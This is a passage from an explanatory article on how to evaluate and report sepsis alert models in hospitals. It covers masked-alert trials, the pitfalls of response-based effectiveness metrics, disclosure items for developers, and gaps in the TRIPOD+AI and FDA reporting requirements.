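One remedy is to calculate some alerts without showing them. The SCREEN trial, which Critical Care Reviews summarizes, compared visible and masked alerts from a simple bedside score on the wards of five hospitals. The alerts don't affect the labels of patients whose alerts are masked. A hospital may be reluctant to hide alerts it trusts, but it can do so before launch, as San Diego did with COMPOSER while physicians reviewed its output. After launch, reviewers who can't see the alerts can judge a sample of charts, though they can't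 tell what would have happened without treatment.

Hospitals should also be careful about judging a system by how staff respond to its alerts. In its guidance, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) assesses effectiveness partly by whether clinicians confirm alerts within three hours and then start treatment. A system could do well on this measure by flagging patients whom doctors were about to treat anyway.

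### What to disclose

The developer should publish enough detail for a reader to rebuild one sample: the onset rule, the event or timer that triggers a prediction, the lengths of all windows, the gap between predictions, and every exclusion, noting any that staff could not apply at the prediction time. For the test, the developer should report the numbers of patients, samples and positives, the threshold and the data used to choose it, the silencing rule, and the number of alerts per patient-day. The report should also state how many correct alerts came before the first sign of treatment and whether staff could see the alerts during the study.

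In 2021, Lauritsen and colleagues proposed adding two of these points to TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. Researchers would describe framing structures such as the prediction window and window shift, and explain their choice of the event that triggers a prediction, including its effect on false alarms.

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update, covers part of this. Its checklist has items for defining the outcome and its time horizon, describing the intended users and the model's place in the care pathway, and explaining any method for handling class imbalance and any recalibration afterwards. It has no separate item for the window shift, the trigger or silencing, so a paper can satisfy the checklist without reporting how often the model runs. Similarly, FDA's labeling rules for sepsis software require a description of the inputs, the outputs and how the developer established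 who had sepsis, but they don't specifically mention alert frequency.
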